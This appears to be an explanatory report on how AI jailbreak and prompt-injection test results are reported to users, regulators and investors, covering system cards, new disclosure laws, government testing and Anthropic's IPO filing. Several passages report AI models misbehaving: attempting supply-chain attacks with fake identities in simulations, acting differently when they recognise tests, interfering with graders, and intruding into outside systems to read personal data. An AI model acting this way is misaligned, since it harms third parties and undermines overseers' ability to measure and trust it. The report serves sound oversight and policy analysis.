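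In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 per cent, and filters outside the model may stop some of those. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol. That is a fair description of the change, but readers who see only that description can't tell that about one request in 12 still got past the model's refusals.

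The number of attempts in a test determines how much a small difference means. In OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94 per cent against the related model Luna. If OpenAI had tried 1,000 independent attacks on each model, the gap could easily be luck. With 10,000 attacks on each, luck would be an unlikely explanation, and a customer worried about prompt injection would have a reason to prefer Luna.

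A developer can also change a rate by changing the test. For its GPT-5.2 card in December 2025, OpenAI removed jailbreak examples on which all its models had been consistently safe, because they no longer helped distinguish between models. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 95 of 100 prompts. If the tester removes 80 of the prompts it answered safely, 15 safe answers out of 20 remain, and the score falls from 95 to 75 per cent although the model has not changed. OpenAI disclosed the filtering, so careful readers could avoid comparing the new scores with older ones.

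OpenAI also reports some regressions in its cards. It said that the faster version of GPT-5.2 scored worse than its predecessor on jailbreak resistance, partly because of grading errors and partly because the model had got worse on some requests for illicit help. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that it had adjusted the refusals of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after their jailbreak resistance fell. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be too low.

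Customers need to match the card to the version they use. OpenAI published a separate document for an October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and later that month an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI also revises existing cards. Six days after publishing the Astra card, it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Anyone who read the card only on launch day missed this warning, though the change log helps people who return to it.

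Many users read only the launch announcement. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* complains that OpenAI's announcement of Astra left out unflattering findings by independent evaluators. In simulations, Astra had attempted attacks on people who maintain open-source software and created fake identities. Socket sells software security, so it has a commercial interest in such stories, but OpenAI itself had reported the findings in its system card.

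When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again after the suspension, it published a detailed list of the cyber harms that the model's filters are and aren't designed to prevent. A business can use this list to check whether the filters cover its main concern, which it can't learn from a rate.

### How 1 per cent becomes 63 per cent

If a system card gives an attack success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

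| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts to attack a model are rarely independent. A 1 per cent success rate could mean that every request has a 1 per cent chance of working each time, or that one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, however often they are repeated. The two models would have the same published rate, so a tester should report how often attackers succeed within a stated number of attempts as well as how often a single attempt works.

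Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8 per cent of the messages broke a model's safeguards, but only 1,179 people, about one in four, succeeded at all. If everyone had sent the average number of messages, more than 1,200, and each message had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of working, practically everybody would have succeeded. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, while people who found a weakness could exploit it again. The 2.8 per cent average therefore doesn't describe a typical beginner or an expert.

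### Comparing models on the same test

Users can make better comparisons when one organisation runs the same test on every model. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but publishes the results for each model. Comparing its figures with OpenAI's still requires care, because the two organisations count different things.

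| Model and type of attack | Published rate | What the rate counts | Tester |
|---|---:|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden instructions | 3.77% | Successful attacks, on average | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber jailbreaks | 8.5% | Requests the model didn't refuse | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical weapons jailbreaks | 1.4% | Successes within one attempt | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological weapons jailbreaks | 2.9% | Successes within one attempt | Gray Swan |
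| Gemini 4 Argon, hidden instructions | 2.3% | Successes within 15 attacks | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, hidden instructions | 94.3% | Successes within 15 attacks | Gray Swan |

A customer who compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77 per cent directly with Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3 per cent could be badly misled. Sol's figure is for a single attack, while Gemini's allows 15. If attacks on Sol were independent, its figure would rise to about 44 per cent over 15 attacks. Even then, the two results wouldn't be comparable, because OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks.

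Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI companies, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, has full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with NVIDIA, but published the poor result for NVIDIA's Nemotron on another benchmark. This is some evidence of independence, though outsiders can't compare the public results with those Gray Swan gives its clients in private.

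### A notice people could use

Most users won't read a system card of a hundred pages or more, and they don't need most of it. They need to know what could happen to them, how likely it is and what they can do about it. A notice for the library's new email assistant could fit on one screen. The figures here are invented.

| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The assistant released on 4 November, with its normal filters on |
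| What can go wrong | A stranger's email could make it reveal your borrowing history |
| How often | It obeyed 12 of 1,000 hidden instructions. When testers could send 15 emails to each account, they succeeded against 14 of 100 accounts |
| Who tested it | The supplier. An outside laboratory ran the same test and counted 15 successes in 1,000 |
| What has changed | The June version obeyed 40 of 1,000 on the same test |
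| What nobody tested | Attachments, and emails in languages other than English |
| What to do | Keep the setting that makes the assistant ask you before it sends anything |

Such a notice would be of little use to an attacker, since it contains no prompts and doesn't describe how the testers wrote their emails. The line about attachments might lead an attacker to try them. The supplier could leave that line out until it had tested attachments, but until then readers would have no reason to be careful with them.

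Some developers may object, with some reason, that ordinary users can't interpret security scores. A reader may think an attack success rate of 0.05 per cent means that a model is safe, although a million independent attacks at that rate would produce about 500 successes. Another may choose a company that publishes nothing over one that publishes a rate of 3 per cent. Experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that people often aren't suspicious enough when information is withheld.

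But these are mostly arguments for explaining scores better. Counts such as "12 of 1,000" show how large the test was, and a comparison with the previous version shows whether the product is improving. Users who don't understand a score can still follow the advice to keep a setting on. Even those who don't read the notice may benefit from it, because journalists, consumer groups and school software buyers can read it and ask difficult questions.

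A simple grade alone would be easier to understand, but it could hide what matters to a particular user. A model might deserve a good overall grade and still be a poor choice for reading strangers' email. A developer could put the grade and the advice at the top, with the counts underneath and a link to the full system card for anyone who wants to check them.

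## What must be disclosed to governments, and what do governments keep secret?

Ordinary users see security test results mostly when someone chooses to publish them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require large developers to disclose some results. But these laws are mainly about catastrophes, and much of the detail goes to authorities that keep it confidential. Governments also test AI models themselves, and have published some results and kept others secret.

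### What four laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and it borrows heavily from the other two. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their tests, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

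| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Similar summaries | Similar summaries, plus a redacted audit report each year from 2028 | A summary, where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| What an authority gets | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours | Incident reports within 72 hours, and summaries of risks from internal use every three months | A full report on the model, including test results, and reports of serious incidents |
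| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | As in California | As in California | Commercial secrets, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| How long the developer keeps the original | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years, or longer for audit reports | 10 years |
| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |

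A summary can leave out most of what a reader needs to judge a test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, which it can do in a system card. The Act doesn't require an attack success rate, the number of attempts or a list of abandoned runs. A developer could probably comply by writing that its tests found no serious increase in risk, whether it ran them once or reported the best of ten runs.

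The Act also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyber attack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model that escapes control. An email assistant that gives a stranger someone's borrowing history falls far below this threshold. OpenAI therefore has no duty under the Act to publish results like its 3.77 per cent failure rate for hidden instructions.

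The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) exempts most developers from the duty to summarise test results. The duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A smaller company that trains a model of that size only has to publish basic facts, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The law acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

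Illinois' dates also leave a gap. The summaries must cover assessments a developer carries out under its published safety framework, but Illinois doesn't require a framework until 1 January 2028. During 2027, a developer could argue that it has nothing to summarise. The gap matters less for companies that California already requires to publish a framework.

The EU asks for more detail, but most of it goes to the Commission's AI Office. Under the Code, a developer gives the office a report on each of its riskiest models, including the results of its evaluations, by the time it releases the model. The public gets a summary at most, so officials may know how often testers broke a model's safeguards when customers do not. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to conduct model evaluations.

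### Who checks a redaction?

Illinois and California require a developer that redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. For example, the developer might note that it removed two failure rates to protect its cybersecurity. METR negotiated similar marked omissions with OpenAI, but Illinois and California require them by law.

The grounds for redaction are broad, so a developer could hide an embarrassing score by calling it a trade secret. In Illinois, from 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and let it see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Redactions must be necessary, so the auditor could report an unjustified one as a breach. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on its findings.

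The developer can then redact the audit report as well. It has 30 days to publish the redacted version and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even if these officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, though the audit provisions don't specify how. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, which would at least preserve it for a later investigation or lawsuit.

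Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's comparison, notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require such audits. Morrison Foerster calls them safety audits of the models, but the Act requires auditors to check only whether the developer has complied with the Act's disclosure and framework rules. Suppose a developer's framework allows release if fewer than 5 per cent of attacks succeed, and 4 per cent succeed against its model. The auditor can confirm that the developer followed its framework without considering whether 5 per cent is a sensible limit.

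### What only the authorities see

Developers use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. An early version of California's bill would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for this internal use. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments instead required developers to send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office. Illinois follows the same approach, and its officials may share these reports only with staff who need to see them.

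Reports of serious incidents are confidential too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that its public records law exempts them. Illinois will publish anonymised totals every year from 2029.

Few test failures would count as incidents. In Illinois, an incident is generally reportable only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons therefore isn't reportable if a researcher finds it before anyone misuses it. The three break-ins that Anthropic discovered in its test logs probably wouldn't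 have counted either, because they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. California's legislators similarly narrowed their definition, limiting some categories to incidents that caused harm.

An employee who knows about a hidden result has more freedom to report it than an outside researcher does. Illinois bars developers from using contracts to silence staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. These employees may go to the authorities if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a catastrophic danger. The Act gives them no similar right to tell journalists or customers. California removed contractors from its whistleblower protections before passing its law. An outside researcher who signs an NDA to join a biological bounty isn't an employee, so she can't count on these protections.

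### How much does a false statement cost?

In theory, customers can infer a lot from a company's silence, but only if they trust what other companies publish. A penalty for lying supports that trust. Illinois prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer who relied on a false summary can't claim damages under this law. Claims under other laws remain possible, such as securities claims by investors.

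The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for these duties, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Legislators cut the maximum fine in California's bill from $10 million to $1 million. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million for giving the Commission misleading information.

Suppose a true summary would cost a developer $20 million in lost sales, and a false one has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected fine for lying is at most $100,000, so any deterrent would have to come mainly from the damage to the developer's reputation. But few developers need to lie, because they can write something vague and true. A larger fine for false statements would not prevent vague summaries unless the law also specified what a summary must include.

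As of December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a fine under these rules. New York and Illinois could not yet have imposed one.

### A US testing framework that the public can't read

The federal government has a separate, voluntary arrangement for testing models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had finalised the framework for these reviews by the beginning of August but hadn't published it in September, and it does not appear to have come out since. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even confirm that a company took part.

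If a company says nothing about the review, its customers can't tell whether it declined, passed or did badly. They learn little more when a company does mention it. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and the process was "productive", which could mean the testers found nothing or a lot. A developer can also wait to see how a review goes before deciding whether to mention it.

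Government testers in these reviews may draw on classified knowledge about weapons, and developers may show them more if they know that what they share won't leak. These are good reasons to keep the attacks and detailed results secret, but they apply much less to the framework, which presumably sets out what the government expects of a model. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework. Publishing the expectations could help developers prepare for a test without fixing the underlying weakness, but the government could avoid that by describing the kinds of test and keeping the questions private, as MLCommons does.

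### Who gets to test first?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has usually tested new American models before their release. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

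A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request to Kelly when his article appeared. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

The request would reportedly only delay British testing, but a delay of a few weeks can have the same effect as ending it, because developers act on findings most readily before a launch. AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, even with no American review before its own.

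The order also affects what the public learns. AISI doesn't publish everything it finds, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes some of AISI's evaluations, and the institute has published work on how to report jailbreaks. The American reviewers have no duty to publish anything. If they take up the time before a launch, the system card may include no government findings, and readers won't know whether a government found a problem.

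### The NIST exercise of October 2024

The results of an earlier American exercise stayed private even though developers helped produce them. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a NIST programme. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of a WIRED investigation, they found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. The targets included Meta's open-weight Llama model, a system that generates video avatars and a security product.

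The researchers also tested NIST's own guidance on the risks of generative AI and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful. That finding would have helped any company following the guidance without helping attackers. NIST never published the report, so the finding stayed private along with the 139 attacks.

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. One participant suspected opposition to the study's connection with diversity and inclusion, and another theory was that the government's priorities had shifted towards weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. The sources agree that politics played a part but disagree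 about how, and an agency can also shelve a report for routine reasons. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing.

Company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers could learn from it directly, but people who had installed Llama or bought one of the other products were left out. Even if NIST had good reason to withhold all 139 attacks, it could have published the number found in each system, the types of harm and the problems with its guidance.

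### What GAO published about four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did something similar with more dangerous material. In spring 2026, its staff posed as ordinary users and tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reports that all four gave information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two did so for an explosive device and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

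GAO named the four products but called them Platforms A to D in the detailed results, so readers can't match a plan to a chatbot. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO also withheld the prompts and the attack instructions. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the work at all (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). He thought staying silent would have meant ignoring the problem.

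The anonymous labels withheld little from users because all four chatbots failed. Anyone who uses one of them knows that it gave dangerous help at least once. If only one had failed, the same labels would have protected its company and cast suspicion on the other three. The labels also kept readers from ranking the platforms, which the evidence couldn't support. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's trials were too few to compare the platforms. It ran only one test on each, and different platforms got different scenarios.

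Withholding the prompts had a greater downside. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic wrote to GAO asking for any further detail it could share, so the company could reproduce the results and perhaps improve its safeguards. GAO could confidentially give each developer the full transcripts from that developer's chatbot without adding much risk, since the developer's own model had produced the answers. FAR.AI did this for the developers in its leaderboard.

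OpenAI had enough information to dispute the findings. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports its complaint that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own research. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a technology entrepreneur's commentary, adds that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, less than 1 per cent, fell short of its current policy. GAO instead assessed what a user could do with the whole conversation, so both could be right. Readers can't check either judgement without the transcripts, but an independent expert with access to them could.

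OpenAI also ran the same requests on GPT-6 Astra and said the newer model generally refused more often. GAO's report includes no outside verification of this claim. The other three developers said they had also strengthened their safeguards since the spring. GAO could test these claims by repeating its prompts on the current models, which is one advantage of having kept the prompts secret.

GAO's tests show that the chatbots' safeguards failed, but they can't show how much more dangerous the chatbots made anyone, because the investigators had no comparison group planning the same attacks without AI. GAO's summary says that the chatbots took hours to produce plans that would otherwise take weeks or months, although the information wasn't new. The claim about speed needs caution. When Anthropic questioned whether AI offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, GAO replied that measuring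 a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

GAO may have found it easier to publish than NIST did because GAO works for Congress, and a senator, Maggie Hassan, had asked for its study. NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose leaders the president appoints, and does not seem to have owed its report to anyone outside the executive branch. Two cases are too few to prove that these differences mattered.

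### When a reported jailbreak takes a model off the market

A government can also act on a result instead of publishing it. In 2026, a reported jailbreak that helped with cyber attacks led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. During a suspension, the developer can't sell the model, and some customers may move to a competitor and stay there. A suspension therefore threatens a large developer far more than a $1 million fine does.

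The threat of suspension could encourage a developer to report a flaw or to hide it, depending on how the government treats companies that come forward. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspension costs a developer $5 million a day. If the developer tells the government about a serious jailbreak, it faces a 10 per cent chance of a 20-day suspension, an expected cost of $10 million. If it says nothing and the government finds out, it faces a 50 per cent chance of a 60-day suspension, an expected cost of $150 million.

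| Chance that the government finds out | Expected cost of telling | Expected cost of silence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | $10 million | $3 million |
| 7% | $10 million | $10.5 million |
| 30% | $10 million | $45 million |

The developer is better off telling the government about the flaw if the chance of discovery is above about 7 per cent. For a jailbreak that one researcher found after months of work, the chance may well be lower, especially if she has signed an NDA. If the government treated concealed and reported flaws alike, the developer would be better off staying silent whenever discovery was less than certain. If the government promised not to suspend a model whose developer had reported the flaw and fixed it promptly, the developer in this example would lose nothing by reporting it.

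Fear of suspension could also discourage developers from testing. A developer that never looks for a certain kind of jailbreak has nothing to report, and state laws that require only summaries of tests may not expose the omission. But competitors would have a stronger reason to look for flaws in each other's models and to exaggerate what they find. Before acting on a competitor's report, a government would need to check it and test whether the competitor's own model had the same weakness.

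If Anthropic was right that less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, the suspension mainly harmed Anthropic's customers, because attackers could have switched to one of those models.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened its public channel for cyber jailbreaks, which gives it a chance to hear about a jailbreak before the government does. The consequences of reporting are harder for the researcher to predict. She may want Anthropic to fix the model without thousands of businesses losing access to it, but she can't look up what would lead the government to order a suspension.

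## What are investors entitled to know?

When the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's investors and customers both stood to lose money. Investors have good reason to ask about serious jailbreaks, but US securities law doesn't entitle them to every test result. It mainly prohibits companies from misleading them about "material" information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. These rules now matter more to AI developers because Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026.

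### When does a jailbreak become material?

The main test for materiality comes from two Supreme Court decisions, TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) and Basic v. Levinson (1988). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would significantly change the "total mix" of information available to a reasonable investor. The total mix includes what newspapers have already reported, so disclosing a widely reported jailbreak may add nothing to it.

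In Basic, the company publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was, and shareholders who had sold before the merger sued. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its size relative to the whole company. A merger can transform a small company, so merger talks may be material even when agreement is far from certain.

The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak found shortly before a launch. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue finds one of these three jailbreaks two weeks before releasing a new model. The figures are invented.

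| Jailbreak | What might happen | Probability | Cost | Expected cost | Material? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Makes the model swear | A few bad headlines | 10% | $5 million | $0.5 million | Almost certainly not |
| Works on most requests for help with cyber attacks, and has no fix yet | The launch slips by three months | 30% | $1 billion | $300 million | Probably |
| Gets help with biological weapons, but took an expert six months to find | The government suspends the model and large customers leave | 2% | $6 billion | $120 million | Quite possibly |

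The biological jailbreak has a lower expected cost than the cyber one, at 1.2 per cent of annual revenue. But a reasonable investor might still want to know about a one-in-fifty chance of losing more than half of annual revenue. The law sets no percentage above which a cost becomes material. In 1999, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, warned companies against assuming that an accounting error below 5 per cent is always immaterial.

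A flaw is more likely to be material if the company depends on a few customers. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, two business customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. A weakness that affected only those two could matter more to investors than one that annoyed a million home users.

### When may a company stay silent?

Federal securities law does not generally require companies to publish every material fact as soon as it arises. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that investors can't sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud. They can still sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

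It may be lawful for the developer with the cyber jailbreak to say nothing about its safeguards. But if it announces that the new model "withstood extensive testing", it has probably told a half-truth. It could correct the statement by adding that testers found a serious weakness and that the launch might be delayed. Investors need to know the likely consequences, which the developer can describe without publishing the jailbreak prompts.

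Silence is riskier when a company is selling shares. Its prospectus, the document that describes an offering to buyers, has to explain the material factors that make the investment risky. Buyers can sue the company over a material omission of required information without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Insiders who know material facts that the public doesn't, such as an engineer who found the cyber jailbreak, must also avoid trading the company's shares.

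Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has its own rule that listed companies must disclose material information promptly except in unusual circumstances. It sometimes accepts a delay if a company can keep the information confidential and early disclosure would harm the company's plans. A developer might argue that it needs a few days to fix a jailbreak before criminals hear about it. Nasdaq enforces this rule, and shareholders generally can't sue a company for breaking it.

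### The Google+ flaw

Companies can also mislead investors by warning them that something might happen when it already has. In March 2018, Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private profile data to outside app developers since 2015. It fixed the flaw but didn't announce it. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention.

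Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already told investors that privacy and security problems could damage its reputation. In its next two quarterly reports, it said there had been no material changes to its risks. After The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw in October, the share price fell and shareholders sued.

A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the claims about those two reports could go ahead. It reasoned that a warning about a future risk can mislead investors if the risk has already become real, and that fixing the flaw didn't remove the problem, because Google's business depends on users' trust and the flaw had exposed their data for three years. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided whether it had misled anyone.

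The decision doesn't require every general warning to include a list of past failures. Courts have disagreed about how far a statement of future risk implies that nothing has gone wrong yet. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar case about Facebook but dismissed it in November 2024 without answering the question.

An AI developer's warning that "our safeguards may be bypassed" might mislead investors if the developer had just found a universal jailbreak that it couldn't fix and that threatened its next launch. On its own, the warning probably misleads nobody, because investors know that every developer's safeguards have been bypassed at some point.

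### What did Anthropic tell investors?

On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement (Form S-1) to the SEC for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It made the filing public on 26 October. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must also release its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Readers can then compare the drafts and see when the company added or softened a warning.

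Anthropic's prospectus has an unusually long risk section. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok and listed its shares in June. Xataka's *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas* apparently measures the documents differently, and puts the shares at 23 per cent for Anthropic and 10 per cent for SpaceX. By either count, risks take up about twice as large a share of Anthropic's prospectus as of SpaceX's. The share is also larger than in the prospectuses of Uber (13 per cent) and Spotify (17 per cent).

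Press accounts of Anthropic's S-1 filing, including NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, describe both general warnings and events that had already happened. Page counts don't show how much investors learned about the models.

| Subject | General warning | What had already happened or was already true |
|---|---|---|
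| Misuse | Filters and monitoring may be circumvented, become outdated or be disabled by accident | In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 targets, with a few successful intrusions |
| Unauthorised actions | AI agents could do harm before anyone can intervene | Four models had got into other organisations' real systems |
| Evaluation | Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models act as intended | Models, including its own, had tried to interfere with systems that test or grade them |
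| Monitoring | Subtle misbehaviour may escape detection | Monitoring didn't cover every internal and external use of the models |

The right-hand column is more useful to an investor and better protects Anthropic against a claim like the one Alphabet faced. Anthropic gave details of the four intrusions during its cyber tests. Each session involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information.

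But none of these entries is a test score. A warning that filters may be circumvented doesn't show how often attacks succeed, how many serious jailbreaks remain unrepaired or how long repairs take. An investor who wants an attack success rate has to look in the system card.

Anthropic also told investors that deciding whether a model is safe to release is a matter of judgement. The New Republic quotes the company's warning that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", which could force it to withdraw or retrain the model. The warning is honest about the limits of testing, but it would apply equally to a developer with excellent tests and one with poor tests.

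The possible losses are large enough to matter even at a low probability. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic doubted in the filing that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also warned that some model behaviour could expose it to lawsuits or reputational harm even if nobody was hurt, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. An embarrassing test result can therefore be material to investors even without an accident.

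### What the company's own posts add

Anthropic had already published a fuller account of the intrusions on its website, and its findings had changed as it investigated. In July it reported three intrusions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search missed a set of transcripts. It noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This intrusion happened in January, three months before the earliest of the three reported in July.

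Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious. This gives investors evidence, but not proof, that there were no other intrusions as serious, because one of Anthropic's own models did the reviewing and the company's first search had missed a case.

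The posts and the prospectus also leave different impressions. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) blames poor operational security but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Both accounts can be true, because a model can stay on its task and still do harm. But an investor who read only the filing's finding would learn less about whether a similar incident could happen again.

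Anthropic kept the filing up to date in at least one important respect. *AI #193*, by thezvi, notes that the company warned in an amended version that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Investors therefore learn where the company thinks it is now, not just that progress could accelerate someday.

### Did Anthropic warn too much or too little?

Nolan calls the filing's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. The blogger thezvi complains instead that Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with the behaviour of the company's models as ordinary. Both descriptions can be fair, since a document can contain a shocking sentence and still be mostly routine.

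Long warnings also serve the company. Xataka points out that a company has less to fear from lawsuits if it warned investors about a problem in advance, and that frank warnings can advertise Anthropic's caution to banks and insurers choosing between it and OpenAI. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly list many risks. When a filing lists every conceivable danger, investors can't easily tell which ones worry the company's engineers.

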